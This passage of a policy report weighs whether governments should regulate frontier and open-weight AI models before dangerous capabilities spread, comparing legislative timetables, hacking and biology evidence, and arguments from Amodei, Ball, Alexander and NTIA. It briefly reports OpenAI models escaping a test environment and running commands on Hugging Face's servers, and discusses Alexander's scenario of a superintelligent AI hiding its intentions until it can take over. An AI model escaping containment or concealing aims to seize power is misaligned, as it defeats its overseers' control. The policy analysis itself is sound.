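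Officials who fear a serious danger but can't yet judge its size have some reason to stop a closed model first and investigate afterwards, because the developer can switch it back on. If the order proves mistaken, users lose access for weeks. But acting this way also lost American developers some trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, writes that customers, especially in Europe, now doubt whether they can depend on American models, and he describes American policy as a licensing regime that the government denies running. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first, after a request from officials.

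Orders like this could also discourage developers from telling the government what they know. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) imagine a company that finds that its next model has a dangerous biological capability. Its executives may keep quiet if no law requires the company to report the finding and reporting it might get the model banned.

The order did not affect open-weight models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Anthropic shut off its models, and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a deliberate response to the order, although one day left Z.ai little time to do more than choose when to release the model.

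### The timetables set against the lag

Suppose an open-weight model gains a dangerous ability four to seven months after a closed model shows it, which is UK AISI's range for hacking. A government that starts work when the closed model shows the ability is in time only if it can make a rule in less than that lag. Otherwise, it has to start earlier by the difference. For example, a law that takes 12 months has to be started five months before the closed model shows the ability if the lag is seven months, and eight months before if the lag is four.

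| Timetable | Months until the rule takes effect | Head start needed, in months |
|---|---|---|
| US export order, under a 2018 statute | Less than 1 | None |
| China's generative AI rules, from the published draft | 4 | None, or a few days |
| SB 53's disclosure duties, from the July amendment | 6 | 0 to 2 |
| EU AI Omnibus, from the proposal | 8 | 1 to 4 |
| SB 53, from its introduction | 12 | 5 to 8 |
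| California, from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 in force | 23 | 16 to 19 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, from ChatGPT's release | 32 | 25 to 28 |
| The same duties, until the AI Office could enforce them | 44 | 37 to 40 |
| EU AI Act, from the proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | 56 to 59 |

Only the export order is comfortably in time across the whole range of lags. The Chinese rules would arrive at almost the same time as the open-weight model if the lag were four months, and the Californian amendment would be in time if it were seven. All three were fast because they built on earlier work. Congress had passed the export statute eight years before, the Chinese agency already had its powers, and Wiener already had a bill in the legislature to amend. No law in the table that started from scratch would have been ready in time.

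If a bill had been introduced in California in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it would take effect around April 2027 on SB 53's timetable. That is eight months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came close to matching Mythos Preview. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in the same month as Z.ai's release, but only because the Commission had begun the process in 2021, with quite different systems in mind.

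Governments would have more time if they learned of an ability before the public did. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. If a developer reported a dangerous ability that far ahead of release, and an open-weight model took four to seven months after release to match it, a government would have 11 to 14 months. A law on SB 53's timetable could be ready, or nearly ready, by then. This estimate is rough because it combines one model's history with a lag measured years later, but it suggests that a duty to report abilities early could help more than a faster legislature.

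Other considerations make the table too optimistic about whether rules can arrive in time. It counts from the day someone proposes a rule, but politicians may argue for months before then. Some of the rules in it bound developers well before a regulator could punish them. The table also uses the lag for hacking, and the lag in biology may be shorter. If an ability spread in two months, only the first timetable would be fast enough.

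### Standing rules and rules begun on a warning

A standing rule is already in force when a new ability appears, so only enforcement remains. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained its powers. If a developer shows a worrying ability in 2027, the office can ask for access to the model straight away, although it may still need months to investigate and defend its decision. A rule started only after a warning has to go through drafting, passage and preparation while the ability spreads. SB 53 came too late for the abilities that worried Wiener in February 2024, but it was in force when Mythos Preview came out.

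Whoever writes a standing rule has to describe what it covers before seeing it. A narrow description may miss the danger that comes. SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty by having developers explain and report their own risks, but that gives the state no power to stop a release. If legislators grant a broad power instead, officials can act against almost anything, and developers can't tell in advance what will provoke them. The export order had this second weakness. Officials could issue it quickly because the statute was broad, but most of the legal and political trouble that followed came from using the statute for something legislators had not described.

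Leicht and Phillips-Robins think much of the preparation can start without a new law. In July 2026 they judged that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill that year, and they wanted CAISI to expand its voluntary reviews and develop tests for open-weight models on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. Without such tests, officials are likely to ban an alarming model or do nothing, because they can't tell whether its release is dangerous.

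Even the fastest order in the table would have been too late for an open-weight release. Lutnick sent his letter three days after Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic could still shut the model off that evening. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived. When the first developer to reach a capability publishes its weights immediately, the capability lag is zero, and only a rule already in force can affect the release.

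## The case for acting before a capability spreads

Few governments can write a rule from nothing in the months before an open-weight model catches up. Supporters of early action conclude that the rule has to exist already. Their argument needs more than a timetable, and it is easier to examine as a list:

1. AI models will soon have some ability that causes severe harm if many people hold it.
2. Once a developer has published the weights of a model with that ability, no rule can retrieve them.
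3. A rule already in force would stop the ability from spreading, or delay it.
4. Governments will not get a clear warning early enough to start work then.
5. Governments should therefore make the rule now.

Much of this case goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might be able to do severe harm, though they did not think the models of 2023 could yet. They proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and a way to enforce both, possibly through licences.

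### Severe harm in many hands

Hacking is the first real test, because an open-weight model has now come close to an ability that people had called dangerous. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits the warnings of April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the effects could be severe if such abilities spread, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Z.ai published the open-weight model, GLM-5.3, in August. More than a month later, Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed, and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

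In late October he reconsidered, after a run of critical software flaws nicknamed "Black October". He largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and he thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for a period of expensive, hurried repair. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for instance, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

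A few months without a disaster is weak evidence that an ability is harmless, and a rise in reported flaws is weak evidence of harm, because defenders find and report flaws too. So far, the evidence from hacking supports a milder premise than the one in the list: the spread of the ability causes costly disruption, which defenders can contain if they work fast. Epoch AI expected roughly this in June, when it wrote that wide access to Mythos-level abilities would force companies to fix flaws much faster.

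The argument that harm could be severe therefore depends mostly on biology. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme.

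Experiments have had mixed results on how much models help novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The advantage almost disappeared in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to teach themselves the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues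 estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models did get further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice from the models was an apparent cause of the result. Many people had taken the result as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can learn from text. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing correctly, but only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice had apparently stopped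 many of the others before their practical skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both replies come from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats. Given these replies, a new trial would probably find a larger effect, but until someone runs one, the premise of severe harm in biology is a reasonable forecast rather than an observation.

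### Repairing the harm when nobody can recall the weights

Hardly anyone disputes that developers cannot recall weights once they are published. An early example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in March 2023 for less than $600 by training Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. They soon took it offline over concerns about cost and safety, but Anderljung and colleagues noted that the instructions for rebuilding it were still public.

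Opponents can accept all this and answer that governments don't need to retrieve the weights if they can protect the targets. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter supporting open weights. In Amodei's reading, they claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. This is plausible for software, because the company that owns a program can use the same open-weight model to find a flaw before attackers do, then fix it once and send the fix to every user.

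Amodei replied that the opposite seems at least as likely. His main example is biology, because human immune systems can't be updated like software. He wants tests before release to settle the question for each ability. But a test can only measure what a model can do, and whether defenders or attackers gain more also depends on how quickly hospitals, software firms and vaccine makers respond.

Developers might also find a way to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which may make open-weight models safer. If such methods work, it would matter much less that a release can't be undone.

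### What a rule could hold back

Anderljung and colleagues collected five cases to show how quickly earlier models had spread.

| Original model | What followed | Time | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates faces | The same model | Immediate | Nvidia published it |
| LLaMA | Copies of its weights | About 1 week | Users leaked them |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | About 3 months | Distillation |
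| GPT-3 | DeepMind's Gopher | About 7 months | Independent replication |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | OpenFold | About 2 years | Independent replication, then publication |

They warned that the cases might not be typical, and wrote that other developers commonly reproduced a new result within one to two years. The lag for hacking in 2026 is much shorter, at four to seven months.

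The cases also suggest that a rule on publishing weights might have delayed StyleGAN and OpenFold. It would have made little difference to Gopher, which DeepMind kept closed, or to LLaMA, because the people who leaked its weights were already breaking Meta's terms.

A more serious objection in 2026 is that the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American rule might restrain only American companies. Amodei concedes that effective testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them. Beijing may also act without an agreement. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts expect China to reconsider its support for open weights as its models approach the frontier. Governments can also try to slow foreign developers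 indirectly, though only at what Khawam (2026) calls "the right chokepoints" in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Supporters only need the rule to delay the spread of a capability. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to how security researchers keep a flaw secret until the company responsible has a fix ready. A delay of a few months could help a lot against hacking, where a fix may take days or weeks. It would help much less against a new virus if, as Amodei says, the defence takes years. This is a problem for the argument, because its best case for severe harm is in biology.

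### Whether a warning will come in time

Developers can't be sure what a new model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues explain that a model's overall accuracy improves smoothly with more computation and data, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. Testers can't check for every skill, and users discover more of them after release. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives a later example. The mathematician Terence Tao expected a set of very hard problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, but OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25%.

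Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a surprise. Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, and its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber abilities, with a range of three to thirteen months. A government planning by that trend would have expected such a model around November 2026, three months after GLM-5.3 came out.

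However, some researchers doubt that skills appear suddenly, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. Even when a model arrived seven months ahead of schedule, cyber abilities had already been rising for years, and anyone who followed the tests knew roughly what was coming.

On 31 October 2024 Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months because the time to prevent risks was running out. It reported that the share of real programming problems the best model could solve on one benchmark had risen from 2% to 49% in a year. It also repeated an earlier forecast that models might pose real risks in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons within two to three years, or by about late 2026.

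Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, shortly before the eighteen months ended on 30 April. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises. The forecast was close to exact for hacking but early at best for biology. In June 2026, Amodei still wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

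The forecast deserves slightly less credit than the dates suggest, because Anthropic built the model that made it come true, and because Anthropic's call for action did not say precisely what would happen by April 2026, which leaves room for a generous reading.

The argument depends more on what governments did in those eighteen months. Anthropic had mainly asked that developers publish their safety policies and test results, and that the law give them a reason to make those policies good. By April 2026, SB 53 was in force in California, and New York and Illinois had passed their own disclosure laws. The EU's duties had taken effect, but nobody could enforce them yet. Congress had not passed the federal law that Anthropic preferred. Governments had therefore done much of what Anthropic asked on disclosure, but little to give developers a reason to write good policies.

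A warning did come in time, but most legislators did not find it convincing. Amodei later wrote that people who judged AI by what it could do at the time saw something like another consumer app. Mythos Preview changed their minds, but GLM-5.3 followed four months later, which is too little time to pass almost any law. The premise holds if "clear warning" means evidence strong enough to persuade a legislature, but the history since 2024 counts against it if the phrase means evidence strong enough for a well-informed official to start drafting.

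### From the premises to a rule now

Even if all four premises are true, there is little evidence for them when the decision has to be made. Kolt and colleagues offer a reason to act anyway. They argue that in a system where damage spreads from one part to another, the downsides of delay tend to multiply, while those of acting early tend only to add up.

They have epidemics in mind. If infections double every three days, a government that waits nine days for better data faces eight times as many cases, while one that locks down nine days too soon imposes nine extra days of lockdown. They also conclude that the case for a strict measure can weaken as evidence improves, because by then the measure may no longer work. They would let regulators tighten a safety standard based on a test's interim results.

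The comparison only partly fits model weights, because an infection grows day by day, while most of the change from publishing weights happens on the day of release. Waiting does little harm before that day and a great deal after it, so a regulator still has to estimate when it will come. The harm from acting early may also multiply, since a rule that blocks useful research also blocks whatever other people would have built on it. Critics of precaution similarly object that it ignores the benefits a new technology would have brought.

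In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei conceded much of the case for waiting. He wrote that laws drafted in 2023 and 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. He based this on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed requirements in advance, he wrote, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks were left out. Laws are harder to rewrite than a company's policy. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for this reason, and Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead.

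Amodei now thinks the risks are definite enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. In his view, requiring disclosure in 2025 was right, but requiring much more then would have been a mistake. "Now" in the argument's conclusion therefore means different dates for different rules.

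The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* goes further than other supporters, arguing that tests before release come too late because the dangerous model already exists by then and someone can steal it. It proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build at all. Such a rule would close that gap, but legislators would have to describe a danger that no model has yet shown, which is where Amodei thinks early laws go wrong.

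### Amodei's position on open weights

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and critics accused Anthropic of wanting one. Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition without making anyone safer, because it would be unlikely to stop terrorists.

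His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, a danger that does not depend on whether the weights are public. His second is misuse by individuals, and he grants that open-weight models may carry more of this risk. He wants tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic likewise said that regulation should depend on measured risk and should neither favour nor penalise open weights.

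The same test could still lead to very different results for open-weight and closed models. If testers assume that users will strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, they may have to block its release but approve a closed model with the same ability. For the most capable models, the rule could then have much the same effect as the ban Amodei rejects, though it would allow weaker open-weight models.

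### Entrenchment

Even if no model ever helped anyone make a weapon, there would be another reason to regulate early. Once companies have built products on a technology and investors have paid for them, both will fight any rule that threatens it. Collingridge raised this worry about the motor car.

Open-weight models can spread quickly. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Cotton's office cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The letter also said that Airbnb runs a chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Cursor, a coding company whose tools military contractors use, built an agent on Kimi. Researchers depend on these models too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for his field.

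These interests can organise quickly. Four days after the first reports of a possible ban, companies published the letter supporting open weights and warning against "premature restrictions", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined them that weekend, although both sell mostly closed models.

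But many people depend on open-weight models because they find them useful, and a legislature ought to weigh that usefulness against restricting them. Early rules also become entrenched, since firms that have paid to comply will want their competitors to pay too. Political resistance has not simply grown with use, either. Amodei describes a strong public backlash against leaving AI unregulated and finds policymakers unusually open to acting. Entrenched use is a good reason to hurry with rules that would take something away from existing users, but a weaker reason to hurry with a rule about future releases, which would not affect models already in use.

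### The commercial interest in early rules

Companies that sell closed models would gain if the law made it harder to give away open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* makes this point about the two companies that have warned policymakers most about open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes his charge as being that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, pushing start-ups and open-source models out of the market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter strengthened this suspicion.

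OpenAI answered that progress in Chinese open-weight models is not a reason to oppose openness, and that the United States needs a national system for evaluating new models quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic also want different rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that required independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement.

The other side stands to profit too. Tom's Hardware notes that none of the letter's first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open one. Both sides' financial motives are a reason to check their claims against independent tests, such as those of the British and American institutes, and to look closely at whom a proposed rule would bind.

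Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026) reports Amodei's defence that the rules would slow the leading laboratories and leave smaller rivals alone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the proposal that accompanied his June essay, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if their developers earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

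These thresholds fairly answer the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but they make the rule less effective at stopping dangerous abilities from spreading. The June proposal would have exempted even Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, because its training took fewer than 7 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's rough estimates. A rule based on what a model can do, as Amodei described it in July, would cover such a model, but smaller developers would then have to pay for at least enough testing to show that they were exempt.

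## The case for waiting, and a worked comparison

Dean Ball made one of the clearest arguments for waiting in the summer of 2024, while California's legislature was debating SB 1047. Ball writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He later advised the White House on AI policy and now works at OpenAI. Supporters of the bill had told him that a legislature that waited for evidence would act too late. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he replied that this could be true only if three things all happened:

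1. AI models leap from doing hardly any harm to doing catastrophic harm, meaning something like $500 million in damage.
2. Nobody controls those models.
3. Governments stay passive while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

He saw four ways a dangerous model might escape control, any one of which would be enough. Its developer might publish the weights from the start, or keep the model closed but guard it badly. An open-weight developer might catch up and publish an equally dangerous model, or a malicious group or state might build its own.

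Ball also expected a later law to be better. Legislators could target the risks that had turned out to be likely, and clear evidence would probably lead to action by Congress, which he thought was better placed than California to regulate AI. He did not want SB 1047 to set a precedent for regulating other new technologies based on speculation. He also warned that AI progress had stalled before and might stall again, though it has not done so since.

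### A leap from harmless to catastrophic

Ball found the leap the easiest part to believe. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the target's value as well as the attacker's skill, so a small gain in a model's ability could lead to a large increase in harm.

The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. Before April 2025 no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. But Claude Opus 4.6 had already averaged 16 steps. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues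 (2026) put more weight on the jump. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, they call the model's skill at building exploits a "step-change" and give it as a main reason for the restricted release.

Taken literally, Ball's condition has not been met. Opus 4.6 was not harmless, and the spread of Mythos-level hacking to open-weight models has so far looked more like costly disruption than catastrophe.

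But the case for early rules only requires abilities to grow faster than legislatures can respond, even if they don't leap from zero. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 the British institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well ahead of that trend too. Even at 4.7 months, the tasks would become almost six times as long in the year that SB 53 took to become binding. Nobody knows yet whether the two models began a faster trend or made a single jump.

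### Models that nobody controls

Ball thought that only a zealot with billions of dollars would publish the weights of a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe. He has been right about the leading Western companies. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg expected Meta's open-weight Llama models to lead the field by the end of 2025. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts that Meta instead delayed its largest open-weight model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed, citing "novel safety concerns".

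Ball also expected Meta and the French company Mistral to hold back if they caught up with a dangerous closed model, because they had investors, employees and a reputation to protect. He did not consider that Chinese companies might be the ones to catch up, and they now lead in open weights. One of them, Z.ai, did roughly what he thought unlikely when it published GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though GLM-5.3 is dangerous rather than catastrophic.

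Ball also seems too confident in closed developers, which he expected to spot abuse by watching their users. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) notes Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of its own experiment, a different problem from the customer misuse that had worried Ball. Its models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

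Ball made the good point that hostile states would not care if California's attorney general sued them. This is partly true of Z.ai as well, so its release supports SB 1047 less than it first seems to.

### Governments that stay passive

Ball did not believe that governments would do nothing. He pointed out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the federal government had taken extraordinary control of the economy and daily life within weeks. If it saw AI as a threat, he wrote, it could use the Defense Production Act to seize a laboratory's computers and even its office furniture.

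American officials were active in 2026. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut off two models. On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, and within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, according to Stout. By the next day, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, House members had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senate negotiators produced a draft bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The administration also wrote but did not publish a framework for reviewing models, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions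 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls a de facto licensing system.

Little of this activity affected published weights. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. Congress was even moving towards more openness, with a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026).

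Ball treated any strong reaction as an answer to the fear of acting too late. But a reaction is only useful if it comes before the weights are public and applies to them. His estimate of 6 to 18 months also turned out to be too long, since GLM-5.3 took four.

He correctly predicted that rejecting SB 1047 would still leave time to act if later models proved dangerous. About eighteen months passed between Newsom's veto and Mythos Preview, and it is hard to name a harm in that period that the bill would have prevented. Legislators could have used the time to write a better rule on dangerous releases, but they did not, and mostly passed disclosure laws instead.

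### Alexander's test

Scott Alexander makes a political case for waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He doubts that open-weight AI can last, but he advises people who worry about AI not to campaign against open weights now.

He argues that the public resents even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then accepts very large ones after the first sign of one. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. Campaigning for precautions therefore uses up a lot of goodwill, so he would do it only where the first small disaster, which he calls a "foreshock", would come too late to act on. He thinks fighting the companies that support open weights would use up all the goodwill that AI safety advocates have and still fail.

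Alexander thinks an AI takeover meets this test. A superintelligent system that wanted power would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, much as Japan hid its plans before Pearl Harbor, and it would judge the timing better than Japan did. There might be no smaller incident beforehand. Researchers may also need years to learn how to make such systems safe, so they can't wait for the first warning to start.

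Hacking with open-weight models does not meet that condition. Alexander expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". Alternatively, defenders might cope by using their own AI. He sees no plausible path to a collapse of the internet in either case, because governments would step in long before that.

Events since August have partially tested Alexander's political theory, with mixed results. The House bill shows how quickly an incident can produce a proposal. But AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, and no American ban on open weights followed. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was pressing lawmakers to keep the models available, partly because they lower costs. The attacks may have been too small to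 cause a panic, or a panic may never produce a ban because so many businesses now depend on open weights. A larger incident could still support Alexander's theory, but the theory doesn't specify how large it would have to be.

His claim about takeover is also weaker than it sounds. A system clever enough to hide perfectly would probably come after less capable ones that hide badly, and people can learn from those. OpenAI's models, for example, got caught. But developers might learn from these failures only how to fix clumsy behaviour, and be no better prepared for a system that waits.

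Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier than hacking but usually puts it in the same category. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. Agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread from person to person on a large scale. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them 1,000 times as deadly, and that an AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people would be enough to make the government act.

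Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time AI doubles an attack's deadliness and the time it multiplies it by 1,000. The likelihood of this depends on how often terrorists make attempts and how fast AI improves, and nobody has measured either rate. As an illustration, assume that terrorists make one serious attempt every two years on average, at random times. If AI took six months to go from the doubling to the thousandfold increase, there would be a 78% chance of no attempt in between. If it took three years, the chance would be 22%. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would help his case. With four attempts a year on average, the chance of no attempt in six months would be only 14%.

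However, an attempt serves as a warning only if the police find out that AI helped and legislators believe it made a difference. Failing that, Alexander hopes that hacking alone will alarm people enough, but what happened in the autumn of 2026 makes that harder to rely on.

### Monitoring before restricting

The US government considered the same choice at about the time Ball was writing. On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not to restrict those then available (NTIA 2024). NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* describes the two options it rejected: restricting the weights immediately, or simply accepting and promoting openness.

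The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It added that a ban would make the evidence harder to gather, because researchers learn about risks partly by studying open-weight models.

NTIA's *Recommendations* describe a monitoring process in which officials would list specific risks and choose early signs of each, such as a closed model gaining a relevant ability. They would decide in advance what level of each sign should prompt them to consider acting, and prepare possible responses. They would also track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for what this report calls the capability lag. The agency accepted that a restriction works best before the ability reaches an open-weight model.

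This position is more demanding than Ball's. Ball trusted the government to react, while NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them well, and asked for the staff and tests to change that. In a summary of the report, NTIA also conceded that its findings offered "relatively little insight" into future releases.

Two years later the government had carried out only part of the plan. CAISI and its British counterpart were testing open-weight models and, at least for hacking, measuring the runway. But when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it cited no published standard for judging the model too dangerous. Monitoring is a good reason to postpone a rule only if someone has also decided what to do when the results are bad.

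### What a mistaken early rule costs

Legislators who regulate early have to define which models a rule covers, and they can easily choose the wrong measure. President Biden's 2023 order described the models of concern as having tens of billions of parameters. Meta soon released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that, according to NTIA, beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Only the older, weaker model was large enough to fit the order's description. Some biological design tools have only a few hundred million parameters, so a rule based on size could miss them.

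Many laws exempt cheaper or smaller models, but AI Frontiers argues that this creates a "regulatory cliff" for open-weight developers. Once a model exceeds the threshold, its developer may become liable for what strangers do with it, without knowing what precautions a court would consider reasonable. A closed developer can at least show that it monitors users and bans some of them. An open-weight developer has no way to limit this uncertain liability, so it may decide not to publish its model.

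The loss would extend beyond one company's product. By August 2025 people had shared more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Llama. If only closed models were allowed near the frontier, researchers and businesses would depend on a few companies for access.

The same article is also a warning to people who favour waiting. It claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage, and less than eight months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An argument based on what models can't do yet may be out of date before a legislature finishes discussing it.

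Some evidence of lost research comes from a study of medical implants by Galasso and Luo, cited in Gans (2024). It found that patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. A fall in patents is not the same as a fall in useful inventions, and some of the missing implants might have harmed patients, but the figure suggests that an unclear rule can discourage research even if courts never apply it.

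Early restrictions can strengthen foreign competitors too. Stout describes research on a 2007 American export rule aimed at China. The rule cut imports of the controlled goods at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. He argues that a ban on open weights would mainly protect a small group of American companies from competition. He may be too confident that a ban would do little else, since he treats the danger mainly as a matter of guarding access to closed models, and guarding access does nothing about an ability that is already in a published file.

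### Option value

Economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting for more information since at least 1974. That year, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* independently showed that an irreversible decision needs a stricter test than an ordinary one. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

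Suppose a road through a forest is worth 100 whether the government builds it now or in ten years, leaving aside what happens in the meantime. The forest will turn out to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability. Its average value is 90, so an official who compares averages will build the road today.

An official who waits ten years learns whether the forest is worth 160 or 20. If it is worth 160 the official keeps it, and if it is worth 20 the official builds the road for a gain of 100. The average of 160 and 100 is 130, which is 30 more than the gain from building the road now. That 30 is the option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

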